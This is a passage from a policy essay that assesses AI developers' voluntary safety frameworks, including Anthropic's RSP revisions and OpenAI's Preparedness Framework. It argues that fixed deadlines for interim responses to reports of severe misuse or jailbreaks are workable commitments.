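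Company frameworks currently give outsiders little to check. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic had described its deployment safeguards, including rapid repair, as general outcomes without measurable procedures. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, with its interim measures, was still in force at the time. The institute also noted that OpenAI gives only illustrative examples of safeguards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

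A company can also drop a voluntary trigger before it is ever used. GovAI, a research organisation, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards ready for the next level of ability. Anthropic abandoned this unconditional promise in February 2026. It now argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still commits to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.

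This argument has some force against pausing, but much less against smaller measures. A developer that stops training or withdraws its best model may lose customers to a less cautious rival. If the developer instead adds a classifier or limits one hacking ability to vetted users, most customers can use the model as before. It could promise to take such steps within a fixed time, whatever its competitors do.

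Anthropic once required itself to test its models every three months, and it finished one round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The company said the delay had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. People who prefer discretion to fixed rules can cite this as a case in which a deadline threatened the quality of the work. Supporters of fixed rules can reply that outsiders would not have learned of the delay without the deadline.

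Thresholds are difficult to write, too. Since February, Anthropic has twice revised its definition of AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and it admits that the definition has "proven difficult to operationalize". In 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. A badly chosen threshold for jailbreaks could even weaken safeguards. If every bypass, even a harmless one, led to a restriction, developers would have a reason to narrow their safety margins.

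These objections apply mostly to committing to a specific remedy in advance. A developer could instead commit to a deadline and a decision-maker for its first response, and leave the lasting repair to its staff's judgement. For example, it could promise that within 24 hours of a credible report of severe misuse, a named executive will either apply a temporary restriction or record why not. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy lacked only the time limit. It already provided for suitable interim measures, two officers to approve them and withdrawal as a last resort.

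The time limit would have to start when the report arrives. Under Anthropic's June promise on severe jailbreaks, it starts only after the company confirms the severity, so a slow confirmation would delay the first measures without breaking the promise. Starting earlier would cause some needless restrictions, because some reports are wrong. But a developer can lift a temporary block within days, while it cannot take back a weapon design or working exploit that a user has already received.
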